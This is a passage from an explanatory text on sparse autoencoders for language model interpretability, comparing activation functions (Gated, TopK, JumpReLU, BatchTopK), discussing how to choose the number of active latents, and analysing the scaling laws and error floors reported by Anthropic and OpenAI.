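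Gao and colleagues tested how much reconstruction error they could remove by correcting only the latents' activation values. They kept the decoder and the set of active latents fixed, and searched for the values that gave the lowest error. In ReLU autoencoders, the best values were larger on average than the ones the encoder had produced. In TopK autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty, the changes were smaller and went in both directions. The correction closed only part of the gap in error between the two designs. The L1 penalty therefore seems to affect which latents an autoencoder learns and activates, as well as their values, and rescaling the values after training cannot change which latents were learned or activated.

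### Four replacements

Each of the four main replacements separates the decision about whether a latent is active from the estimate of its value. The Gated autoencoder does this with two sets of encoder weights:

$$z = \mathbb{1}\left[W_{\mathrm{gate}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{gate}} > 0\right] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{mag}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{mag}}\right)$$

The first factor is 1 for the active latents and 0 for the rest, and the second gives the active latents' values (⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry). To save parameters, both use the same reading directions, apart from a scaling factor for each latent. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer shrinks the values. But the gate's step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so the loss includes a third term that measures how well the gate's positive pre-activations would reconstruct the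 activation. This extra reconstruction accounts for the additional compute.

TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted from a design of 2013, needs no penalty at all:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\right)$$

The training loss is the squared error alone, and a developer can choose L0 directly instead of searching for the right λ. But every token gets exactly *k* latents, however simple or complicated it is. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably not ideal and would have preferred to fix only the average number of latents per token.

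JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold. Writing $\pi_i$ for the pre-activation of latent *i* and $\theta_i$ for its threshold,

$$z_i = \begin{cases} \pi_i & \text{if } \pi_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of active latents. This penalizes the quantity that the L1 penalty only approximates. The difficulty is training the thresholds. On any single token, a tiny change in a threshold almost never changes which latents are active, so the gradient is zero. Averaged over all tokens, though, the loss does change, because a few tokens have pre-activations right at the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that the gradient of this average is

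$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \left(\mathbb{E}\left[2\theta_i\, w_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \mid \pi_i = \theta_i\right] - \lambda\right) p_i(\theta_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the latent's writing direction and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of its pre-activations at the threshold. The expectation inside the brackets is the reconstruction error that the latent saves on those borderline tokens, and λ is the price of activating it. If the latent saves less than λ, training raises the threshold, and if it saves more, training lowers it.

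The program estimates this gradient from the tokens in a batch whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window around the threshold. Too narrow a window makes the estimate noisy, and too wide a window makes it biased. In this version of JumpReLU, the penalty trains only the thresholds, and all the other weights are trained on the squared error.

BatchTopK relaxes TopK by fixing the number of active latents over a whole batch instead of for each token. For a batch of *B* tokens, it keeps the *Bk* largest pre-activations, regardless of which tokens they belong to. Suppose *k* is 2 and a batch has two tokens, the first with pre-activations of 5, 4 and 3 and the second with 1, 0.5 and 0.2. TopK would keep 5 and 4 for the first token and 1 and 0.5 for the second. BatchTopK would keep 5, 4 and 3 for the first and only 1 for the second.

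After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace this rule with a single threshold for all latents, which they calculate by averaging the smallest value kept in each batch over many batches. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this stops a token's latents from depending on the rest of its batch. Bussmann and colleagues' trained autoencoders activated one latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The marker at the start of a text, whose activation carries little information, was among the tokens with the fewest active latents.

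| Method | A latent is active if | Sparsity term in the loss | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | its pre-activation is positive | sum of the values | varies; adjusted through λ |
| Gated | its gate is positive | sum of the gate's positive pre-activations | varies; adjusted through λ |
| TopK | it is among the *k* largest for the token | none | exactly *k* |
| JumpReLU | it exceeds its own learned threshold | number of active latents | varies; adjusted through λ |
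| BatchTopK | it is among the *Bk* largest in the batch | none | varies; average fixed at *k* |

### How the methods compare

Gao and colleagues compared several activation functions at a width of 32,768 latents. At the same L0, TopK had lower error than ReLU and ProLU, an earlier function with a threshold, and about the same error as Gated. When they held L0 at 128 and widened the dictionaries, TopK's error fell faster than ReLU's, so its advantage grew. This suggests that the choice of function matters most for dictionaries with millions of latents. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had used a ReLU with an L1 penalty.

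The differences among the newer methods are smaller. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on three layers of Gemma 2 9B. JumpReLU had a lower error than Gated at every level of sparsity, and its error was equal to or slightly lower than TopK's. It also takes less compute to run than TopK, which has to partly sort the pre-activations. People and language models rated randomly chosen latents from all three designs as about equally interpretable.

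Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than both TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. On the Gemma model, however, JumpReLU had a better downstream loss than BatchTopK with about 32 or 64 active latents, and BatchTopK did better only with 16. The ranking of methods can therefore depend on whether they are compared by reconstruction error or downstream loss.

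JumpReLU and methods that fix the number of active latents remain the main choices. Google DeepMind used JumpReLU for Gemma Scope. In January 2025 Anthropic published its own JumpReLU recipe, which *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes. The recipe replaces the count of active latents with a smooth function that is close to 1 for any clearly active latent, and it uses the approximate gradient to train the encoder's weights as well as the thresholds. The two Qwen suites of 2026 have round numbers of active latents, which suggests that both use TopK or a variant of it.

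### Changing the number after training

A researcher might want to use one autoencoder at several levels of detail, with few latents for a quick look and more for a faithful reconstruction. Gao and colleagues tested this by training TopK autoencoders with one value of *k* and running them with others. Each additional latent lowered the error up to the trained value and slightly beyond it, but adding more made the error substantially worse. The effect on downstream loss was milder. The error likely rises because a latent gets no gradient from tokens on which it is outside the top *k*, so training never corrects the value it would have there.

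Adding a second loss fixes the problem. If $\mathcal{L}(k)$ is the squared error with the *k* largest latents active, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k)$$

With the second loss, the error improved steadily at every number of latents tested, although it was slightly higher at *k* itself. The second loss also made it safe to switch to a fixed threshold after training, which lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. Without this loss, a fixed threshold did worse than TopK whenever more than *k* latents were active on average.

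Gao and colleagues also found that training a ReLU autoencoder with a weak L1 penalty and applying TopK afterwards sometimes works better than training it with a strong penalty. This fits the account of shrinkage, since a weaker penalty shrinks each value less.

A researcher can also shorten the dictionary itself. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) compared two ways to do this on Gemma 2 2B: keeping only the most important latents of an ordinary TopK autoencoder, and Matryoshka training, which adds losses for reconstructions that use only the first part of the dictionary. The Matryoshka autoencoders had lower reconstruction error, but the latents of the shortened TopK autoencoders were more interpretable.

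### Why a better frontier can mean a worse dictionary

Gao and colleagues point out that improving the frontier stops being useful at the extreme. An infinitely wide autoencoder could have a latent for every possible direction of the activation. With *k* = 1, it would reconstruct every activation perfectly by scaling the matching latent to the right length. But its latents would only list the activations, without showing what they have in common.

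Suppose a model has two features, one along each axis of a two-dimensional space. Two latents, both allowed to be active, can reconstruct every activation perfectly and represent each feature separately. With 32 latents pointing in evenly spaced directions, every activation is within about 5.6 degrees of the nearest one, so a single active latent leaves a squared error below 1%. This second autoencoder is sparser and almost as accurate, but most of its latents represent a fixed mixture of the two features. The number of directions needed grows exponentially with the dimension, so no real dictionary comes close to covering them all. Training can still favor mixtures in less extreme cases.

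Researchers can check this directly in artificial data with known features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generated activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and trained several kinds of autoencoder on them. Matching pursuit, which picks each latent according to what the earlier ones have left unexplained, had the lowest error, but its latents matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best latents overall, despite reconstructing the data badly.

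### Choosing L0

Papers on sparse autoencoders usually report results for a range of L0 values and leave the choice to the reader. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that there is a correct L0, the average number of features active in the subject model, and that latents mix features together at any other value.

One of their examples shows why. Two perpendicular features each have strength 1, and only one latent may be active. The first feature is present alone on 40% of tokens, both are present on another 40%, and neither is present on the remaining 20%. A latent for the first feature reconstructs the first group perfectly but has a squared error of 1 on the second group, where it misses the second feature, so its average error is 0.4. A latent that mixes the features in a ratio of 3 to 2 has an error of about 0.31 on the first group and 0.08 on the second. Its average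 error is lower, at about 0.15, so training favors the mixture.

They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders on artificial activations with five features, of which two were active on average. The first feature tended to appear with each of the others. With an L0 of 2, the autoencoder learned all five features. With an L0 of 1.8, it moved away from the correct solution even though they had started it there, and the latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the first. This component was negative when the first feature tended not to appear with the others. They suggest that a latent for French poetry might likewise contain a negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

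In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, an autoencoder trained with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. Training with an L0 of 18 still gave many correct latents, but an L0 of 5 distorted all the latents. With 5 active latents, the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 and the trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, so the correct dictionary would rank lower on a frontier chart.

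Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that if some tokens have more than *k* active features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. But the proof assumes an autoencoder without biases, in which adding a small positive component of another feature, even an uncorrelated one, always reduces the error. So it doesn't explain the negative components they observed, or why the mixing disappeared when they removed the correlations.

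Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so there they relied on indirect evidence. Latents that share a component of the same feature should point in more similar directions, which raises the average similarity between writing directions:

$$c_{\mathrm{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(w_i, w_j)\right|$$

In the artificial data, this measure was lowest at the correct L0. For autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing, which predicts a labelled property of a text from a handful of latents, also worked best at an L0 near 200. Most of the open autoencoders surveyed had an L0 below 100.

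The evidence that L0 can be too low is stronger than the evidence for any particular value. On one layer of the Gemma model, the measure hardly changed across a wide range of L0 values above 200, and its minimum lay somewhere in that range. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, so a single L0 may not suit every latent. This may be why JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each latent, did better than BatchTopK at high L0.

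The right L0 probably also depends on width. In the artificial data, a dictionary with room for only 25 of the 50 features did best at an L0 of about 7.6 instead of 11. If the same holds for language models, a dictionary with millions of latents would need more than 200 active at once. L0 can also be too high. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that latents matched known properties better as *k* increased, but worse again at *k* = 512, where many latents are dense.

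The later results in *SynthSAEBench* complicate the idea of a correct L0. Its dictionaries had a quarter as many latents as the data had features, which is closer to the case of a language model. No L0 between 15 and 45 gave latents that identified their features reliably. With more active latents, the autoencoders missed fewer occurrences of a feature but produced more false positives. The best design had an F1 score, which combines both kinds of error, of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for simple classifiers trained on labelled examples.

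Choosing L0 automatically has not worked well so far. One method adds latents on each token until their combined strength roughly matches the length of the activation, but it tends to activate far more latents than a person could read. In the tests in *ClasSAE* (2026), a version of this method had an L0 of about 1,184, compared with a target of 380 for the other methods. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried adjusting L0 during training to minimize the similarity between writing directions, which worked on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. A developer therefore has to train a series of autoencoders with different L0 values, which takes a lot of compute when each has millions of latents.

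If a developer can do only one training run, starting with an L0 that is too high is probably safer than starting with one that is too low. On the artificial data with 11 active features, lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training recovered the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many features wrong.

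## How does reconstruction error fall as latents and compute grow?

A developer can lower the reconstruction error while keeping the number of active latents fixed by making the dictionary wider and training it on more tokens. Both require more compute, so it helps to estimate before a large run how much they will reduce the error. Teams at Anthropic and OpenAI did this by training many smaller autoencoders and fitting curves to the results. In both cases the curves were close to power laws.

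### Power laws, exponents and floors

A power law relates the error $L$ to the width $n$ (or to compute, or anything else that grows) by

$$L = a\,n^{-b}$$

With exponent $b$, multiplying the width by $k$ divides the error by $k^b$, whatever the starting width. With an exponent of 1, doubling the width halves the error. With an exponent of 0.5, halving the error takes four times the width, and with 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. A power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, so a researcher can fit a line to small runs and extend it to predict the error of a larger one.

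Many fits add a constant:

$$L = a\,n^{-b} + e$$

The constant $e$ is the floor, and the other term is the reducible loss. Only the reducible loss follows the power law, so the line on the chart flattens as it approaches the floor. Gao and colleagues did not expect their autoencoders to have a floor, because a large enough dictionary can reconstruct anything, but adding a floor term to the equation improved their fits substantially.

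The fits from the two companies measure different quantities:

| Fit | What falls | What grows | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | training loss (squared error plus L1 penalty) | compute | weight of the L1 penalty |
| Gao and colleagues, compute law | normalised MSE | compute | active latents |
| Gao and colleagues, width law | normalised MSE at convergence | width | active latents |
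| Gao and colleagues, joint law | normalised MSE at convergence | width and active latents | subject model |
| Gao and colleagues, subject models | normalised MSE | width and size of the subject model | 32 active latents |

### Anthropic's fit of the training loss

Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published *Scaling laws for dictionary learning* in April 2024, a month before Templeton and colleagues published the Claude 3 Sonnet paper. Both groups measured the training loss. This is a natural choice for an autoencoder with an L1 penalty, because error and sparsity both change from run to run and the loss combines them into one number. Templeton and colleagues defended the loss as a rough proxy for quality, though they had little confidence that it was the best one. They found that, with the penalty's weight set to 5, dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents,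 fewer active latents per token and fewer dead ones.

Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so at a fixed compute budget, training more latents means training for fewer steps. Anthropic's team varied both and recorded the combination with the lowest loss at each budget. Over the range they tested, this lowest loss fell roughly as a power law in compute. The best number of latents and the best number of steps also grew roughly as power laws, with the number of latents growing somewhat faster.

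The team does not give the exponents in the text, but we can put bounds on them. If the best width grows as compute to the power $p$, the number of steps must grow as compute to the power $1 - p$, because compute is proportional to width times steps. Width grows faster than steps, so $p$ is more than one half. With ten times the compute, the best number of latents therefore grows by a factor of more than about 3.2, and the number of steps by less than that. The team warned that this balance might shift at larger budgets.

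The whole sweep used a single learning rate, which could have distorted the fitted slopes. When the team later varied the rate, the best value fell as the compute budget grew. A rate that suited the middle of the sweep would therefore have been too high for the largest runs and too low for the smallest.

A scaling law for the training loss also doesn't describe how reconstruction error changes. The loss can fall while the squared error rises, as in the five-latent example in the first section. When Anthropic's loss falls with compute, some of the improvement may come from a smaller sparsity penalty rather than better reconstruction.

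### OpenAI's joint law for width and active latents

TopK avoids this problem, because the number of active latents is fixed and the loss is the error alone. Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders of various widths $n$ on GPT-4, with $k$ between 32 and 512, until the error stopped falling. They then fitted one formula to all of them:

$$L(n,k) = \exp(\alpha)\,k^{\beta_k}\,n^{\beta_n + \gamma \ln k} + \exp(\zeta)\,k^{\eta}$$

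| Coefficient | Value | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | −0.50 | overall size of the reducible loss |
| $\beta_k$ | 0.26 | how the reducible loss changes with $k$ |
| $\beta_n$ | −0.017 | how the reducible loss changes with $n$ |
| $\gamma$ | −0.042 | how the exponent for $n$ depends on $k$ |
| $\zeta$ | −1.32 | overall size of the floor |
| $\eta$ | −0.085 | how the floor changes with $k$ |

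For any fixed $k$, this is an ordinary power law with a floor. With the coefficients filled in, it becomes

$$L = 0.607\,k^{0.26}\; n^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)} + 0.267\,k^{-0.085}$$

With $k$ = 32, the exponent is 0.017 + 0.042 ln 32 = 0.163, the coefficient of the power of $n$ is 1.49, and the floor is 0.199. A dictionary of 1,048,576 latents therefore has a reducible loss of 1.49 × 1,048,576$^{-0.163}$, or about 0.157, and a normalised MSE of 0.36. With 16,777,216 latents, the reducible loss falls to 0.100 and the normalised MSE to 0.30. Increasing the number of latents sixteenfold thus removes about a sixth of the error, and the floor makes up two thirds of what remains.

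An exponent of 0.163 means that halving the reducible loss takes 2$^{1/0.163}$, or about 70, times as many latents. The same calculation for larger values of $k$ gives a steeper curve and a lower floor:

| Active latents | Exponent | Floor | Predicted error, 1 million latents | Predicted error, 16 million latents | Growth in width that halves the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 71 times |
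| 128 | 0.221 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 23 times |
| 512 | 0.279 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 12 times |

According to this law, lowering the error takes a much smaller proportional increase in the number of active latents, $k$, than in the size of the dictionary. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 in a dictionary of a million latents reduces the predicted error from 0.36 to 0.28. To reach 0.28 with $k$ still at 32, a developer would need about 75 million latents. However, raising $k$ to 128 gives a person four times as many latents to read on every token.

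All the predictions in the table are extrapolations. OpenAI's plot of the joint law ends below one million latents. OpenAI left the dictionary with 16 million latents out of the fit because it had not converged, and could only plot its best checkpoint next to the curve for the converged runs. If the law holds at that width, the dictionary's actual error should be somewhat higher than the law predicts for its value of $k$, since further training would have lowered the error.

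The law also has to fail when $k$ gets close to the number of dimensions in the residual stream, because reconstruction then becomes trivial. Gao and colleagues saw this on GPT-2 small, whose stream has 768 dimensions. Under the joint law, the error depends more steeply on the number of latents as $k$ rises, but at $k$ = 512 it became much less sensitive to the number of latents. GPT-4's stream presumably has many times more dimensions, so 512 active latents are probably still few enough for the law to hold there.

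### The compute law and its different floor

The joint law describes autoencoders trained until they stop improving, whatever that costs. Gao and colleagues also fitted the lowest error they could reach with a fixed amount of compute, whether or not the run had converged:

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

Here $C$ is the autoencoder's training compute as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The formula gives an error of 0.31 at one ten-millionth of GPT-4's compute and 0.24 at a hundred times that amount. Halving the reducible loss takes about 3,800 times as much compute. If the formula held up to $C$ = 1, an autoencoder trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would still have an error of about 0.15. The smallest autoencoders did not follow the trend.

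The compute law's floor of 0.09 is hard to reconcile with the joint law. The paper does not give the $k$ used for the compute law, but no value in the range of the joint fit would make the two agree. The joint law's floor is 0.16 even with 512 active latents, and it would fall to 0.09 only with about 360,000. If the compute law used $k$ = 32, it would predict an error below the joint law's floor of 0.20 for any budget above about 0.04% of GPT-4's compute. A run stopped early cannot do better than the best converged run, so at least one of the floors must be wrong.

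A likely reason is that these data constrain the floor only weakly. The plotted budgets run from roughly a billionth to a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and over this range the fitted error falls from 0.41 to 0.24. A power law with no floor can pass through the same two end points and differ from the fitted curve by only about 0.005 in between, and one with a floor of 0.15 stays within 0.007. The measurements would have to be accurate to within 1% or 2% to tell such curves apart. Gao and colleagues report that including a floor improved both fits substantially, so there probably is a bend in the data, but the error at which the curve would eventually level off is much less certain.

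The choice of floor makes almost no difference within the range of the data, but it matters when predicting the error of a much larger dictionary, because the floor makes up most of the prediction that far outside the range.

### How many tokens a wider dictionary needs

Wider dictionaries also need more tokens to converge. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4 and $n^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small. Compute is proportional to width times tokens, so the compute for a converged run on GPT-4 grows as $n^{1.65}$. Doubling the width takes about 1.6 times as many tokens and 3.1 times as much compute. Going from 1 million to 16 million latents takes 6 times as many tokens and 97 times as much compute, and is predicted to reduce the error from 0.36 to 0.30 at $k$ = 32.

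By the same relation, ten times the compute would let a developer train about four times as many latents to convergence, on 2.5 times as many tokens. Anthropic trained to get the best result from a given amount of compute rather than to reach convergence, but it also increased the number of latents faster than the amount of data.

These exponents also help estimate the compute needed for the very large dictionaries that OpenAI has speculated about. An earlier section estimated that training a dictionary with a billion latents on 40 billion tokens would take about three times the compute of GPT-3. But 40 billion tokens were not enough for 16 million latents to converge. A billion latents would need over 14 times as many tokens as 16 million, which means at least 570 billion tokens and roughly 45 times GPT-3's compute. With 32 active latents, the joint law predicts an error of 0.25 for such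 a dictionary, compared with 0.30 for one with 16 million latents.

The exponent of 0.65 is a rough estimate because the team tried only a coarse set of learning rates, and the number of tokens needed to converge depends heavily on the rate. In one sweep, autoencoders of the same width needed between 2.0 and 7.9 billion tokens. The team describes the fits for GPT-4 as especially noisy. The best learning rate for reaching convergence was about a quarter of the best rate for a limited compute budget, so a developer has to decide which to aim for before training starts.

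No exponent this far below 1 can hold forever. A latent learns mainly from the tokens on which it is active. The average latent is active on a fraction $k/n$ of the tokens, so if the number of tokens grows as $n^{0.65}$, the number of tokens each latent learns from is proportional to

$$\frac{k}{n} \times n^{0.65} = k\,n^{-0.35}$$

The average number of training examples per latent shrinks towards zero as the number of latents grows, falling to 38% of its previous value with every 16-fold increase. At some point latents would have too few examples to learn a direction from, and the number of training tokens would then have to grow about as fast as the number of latents.

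Gao and colleagues mention as a slight exception that the exponent could stay very slightly below 1, because with their initialization an infinitely wide TopK autoencoder would reconstruct perfectly before any training. They don't expect this to matter at realistic widths.

The average latent in OpenAI's largest dictionary still had plenty of training examples. With 32 latents active per token, for instance, 40 billion tokens would give each of the 16.8 million latents about 76,000 examples on average. Rare latents have far fewer, so they would probably run short first if the number of tokens kept growing more slowly than the number of latents.

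### Larger subject models are harder to reconstruct

Gao and colleagues tested whether a law fitted on one language model applies to others, using a series of models built like GPT-4 whose training compute spanned about six orders of magnitude. With $k$ held at 32, larger models needed more latents to reach the same normalised MSE. Their exponents were also worse, meaning that each doubling of the dictionary removed a smaller share of the error. The gap between small and large subject models therefore widens as the dictionaries grow.

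The results on GPT-2 small are consistent with this. The width exponent there is about 0.26, so halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents. On GPT-4 with $k$ = 32, halving the reducible loss takes about 70 times as many. The comparison is rough because the value of $k$ for GPT-2 small is not stated and including an irreducible loss term in the fit changes the exponent.

Holding $k$ fixed may exaggerate the effect. If a larger model has more features active on each token, 32 latents will cover a smaller share of them, and under the joint law the exponent is worse when fewer latents can be active. An experiment that raised $k$ along with the size of the subject model could measure how much of the difficulty comes from the fixed $k$ and how much from the larger model having more features to find.

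OpenAI's results suggest that the power-law form is more general than its fitted parameters. Error fell roughly as a power law on both GPT-2 small and the GPT-4 family, and with TopK and several other activation functions. But the exponent changed with the number of active latents, the activation function and the subject model, and the error also varied between layers of the same model. A developer who wants to predict the error of a large autoencoder on a new model would therefore have to train a series of small ones on that model first.

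### Is error at different widths a fair comparison?

The language model scaling laws that these fits imitate describe how well a model predicts text, which is the model's purpose. Sparse autoencoders are trained for their latents rather than to copy activations, as Gao and colleagues point out. They also say that comparing the error of dictionaries with different widths is "not a fair comparison". A wider dictionary can get a lower error simply because it has more latents to choose from. For this reason they call the compute law "arguably unprincipled".

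A wider autoencoder can describe each activation in more detail with the same number of active latents, even if its latents are no more meaningful. This is because there are more possible combinations of active latents. Specifying which 32 are active takes about 522 bits when there are 1,048,576 latents and about 650 bits when there are 16,777,216.

A larger dictionary can lower reconstruction error even on data with no structure to learn. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with $k$ = 32 on random Gaussian vectors in 768 dimensions, the same number as in GPT-2 small. The error fell as the dictionary grew, but with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with 0.26 for GPT-2 small. At these rates, sixteen times as many latents would remove about 10% of the error on random data and about half of it on GPT-2 small. Most of the improvement on the language model therefore seems to come from structure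 in its activations. The experiment can't show whether the latents match features that the model uses, because a dictionary can exploit structure without doing so.

The objection also applies to the width law, since that law compares the error of different widths. The team claims only that the law estimates the best reconstruction their method can reach at each width with unlimited compute. They write that in practice, a developer would want to stop training somewhere between the run that uses the least compute and full convergence.

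Another problem with measuring size by width is that width counts dead latents. Most latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary were dead, so a curve plotted against width would place it at almost three times its number of live latents.

### Where the exponent might come from

A fitted exponent describes how fast the error falls without explaining why. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, proposed an explanation that treats latents as a limited supply to be divided among the subject model's features. Suppose that feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, that every latent serves only one feature, and that the features' directions do not interfere. The expected loss is then

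$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i)$$

where $n_i$ is the number of latents that serve feature $i$, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains on that feature. Training has to find the division of the $n$ latents that makes this sum smallest.

If every feature is a single direction that is either on or off, one latent per feature is enough. The best autoencoder with $n$ latents then covers the $n$ most common features, and its error comes from the rarer ones. If the frequency of the $i$th most common feature, $p_i$, is also proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the total frequency of the features beyond the $n$th is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, so the error is a power law in width with exponent $\alpha$. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the coefficient in the joint law.) Under these assumptions, OpenAI's exponent of 0.163 would mean that a feature twice as far down the frequency ranking is about 2.2 times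 as rare. That is close to Zipf's law, the pattern in which the second most common word in a language appears about half as often as the most common.

This account fits Anthropic's finding that larger dictionaries pick up concepts roughly in order of how common they are, but it can't fully explain how error scales in TopK autoencoders. OpenAI's exponent rises from 0.163 at $k$ = 32 to 0.221 at $k$ = 128, where $k$ is the number of latents the autoencoder may activate. How often a feature appears depends on the subject model and its text, not on $k$, and the account includes no limit on active latents that could explain the change.

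Feature manifolds, which are features that vary along a curve or surface, allow a different explanation. Michaud and colleagues trained small ReLU autoencoders on points around a circle. With more latents, each one covered a shorter arc and the loss fell a little further, and it kept falling until the circle had taken up dozens of latents. If the loss on each feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$ in this way, the outcome depends on which of the two exponents is smaller:

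- When $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, the error falls as $n^{-\alpha}$, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents.
- When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the error falls as $n^{-\beta}$, and the number of features found grows only as $n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. Most new latents go to common manifolds that the dictionary already covers.

If $\beta$ is 0.163 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, for example, sixteen times as many latents would cover only 8.6 times as many features. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues found that even when only the most common feature was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered just 3 million features.

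A developer cannot tell from the error curve which case applies, because both produce a power law and an observed exponent of 0.163 could be either $\alpha$ or $\beta$. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open, since nobody knows how often a language model's true features occur or what shape its manifolds have. Their toy experiments do give one reason for optimism. When the points varied in distance from the center as well as in direction, the loss stopped improving after a few latents, and the autoencoders did not use more latents on the same manifold. If features in real models vary in strength like this, manifolds may take up few of the extra latents.

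## Why does the error not fall to zero?

The scaling laws of Gao and colleagues include a constant error floor, about 0.20 for GPT-4 with 32 active latents, even though an autoencoder with a latent for every direction could reconstruct any activation perfectly. But the error can approach zero extremely slowly as latents are added. Suppose only one latent may be active. The possible directions in a space of $d$ dimensions form a sphere of $d - 1$ dimensions, so halving the angle between a typical activation and its nearest latent takes $2^{d-1}$ times as many latents. This divides the squared error by four, so the error falls as $n^{-2/(d-1)}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. For GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the exponent is 0.0026, and halving the error would take about 10¹¹⁵ times as many latents. More active latents help a great deal, but the example shows that an error can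 be falling toward zero and still look constant on any chart. A fitted floor therefore describes error that hardly changed over the widths tested.

### Structured and unstructured activations

Scaling laws for language models also have a floor on the loss, because even a perfect model can't predict the next word of a text with certainty. This reason doesn't apply to an autoencoder, which receives as input the same vector it has to output.

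Gao and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the error levels off above zero. They suggest that activations contain components ranging from highly structured to completely unstructured, and that the error on less structured components falls more slowly with width. The exponent was 0.04 in their experiment on random Gaussian vectors, compared with 0.26 for GPT-2 small, which supports the second part of this suggestion.

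Suppose, for example, that structured and unstructured components each contribute 0.20 to the error of a dictionary with 1,000 latents, and that their errors fall with these two exponents.

| Latents | Error on structured part | Error on unstructured part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.40 |
| 1 million | 0.033 | 0.152 | 0.18 |
| 1 billion | 0.006 | 0.115 | 0.12 |

The curve for total error bends on a logarithmic chart because the steep part shrinks until mostly the shallow part remains. Fitting a power law with a floor to the first two rows and the widths between them would give a positive floor, even though both parts are still falling.

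OpenAI's scaling law, which has a constant floor of 0.20, predicts an error of 0.25 for a billion latents with 32 active. If that floor were instead a component that falls with an exponent of 0.04 from one million latents onwards, the total error would be about 0.20.

The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4's activations contain noise. An activation is a fixed function of the text before it, so nothing in it is literally random. "Noise" here can only mean content that a sparse sum of directions describes badly, which could include content with some other kind of structure.

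### Splitting the error into two parts

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for structure in the error itself. They took the error vector, which is the activation minus its reconstruction, and fitted the linear map $B$ that best predicts it from the activation:

$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + r$$

The linear error is $Bx$, and the nonlinear error is the remainder $r$. The experiment used the open autoencoders from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope and about 247,000 activations, 150,000 to fit the map $B$ and the rest to test it.

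The split is useful because different failures should end up in different parts. Suppose a model has three features along the three axes of its space, and a dictionary has latents for only the first two. For the activation (2, 0, 1), the reconstruction is (2, 0, 0) and the error is (0, 0, 1). A linear map that copies the third coordinate predicts this error exactly, so a missing feature shows up as linear error. Now suppose that the dictionary has the third latent too, but the latent stays inactive whenever its feature is weaker than 0.3. The error is then 0.2 at a strength of 0.2 and zero at a strength of 1, and no linear map can produce both. (Real features are not perpendicular, so the separation is less clean than this.)

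Across all the autoencoders, the linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vectors. The map did more than correct for shrinkage. The Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% too short, but a map that only lengthened them would predict errors parallel to the activation, with a cosine similarity of 1. The actual similarity was about 0.5.

As dictionaries got wider, the error shrank and the linear map explained a smaller share of it. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, these changes cancelled out, so the nonlinear error stayed a roughly constant share of the activations' variance across dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million latents with the same number of active latents. For example, if the unexplained variance falls from 30% to 24% and the linear share of it falls from 50% to 37.5%, the nonlinear error is 15% of the variance both times. At four other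 layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, though Engels and colleagues had few dictionaries to compare there.

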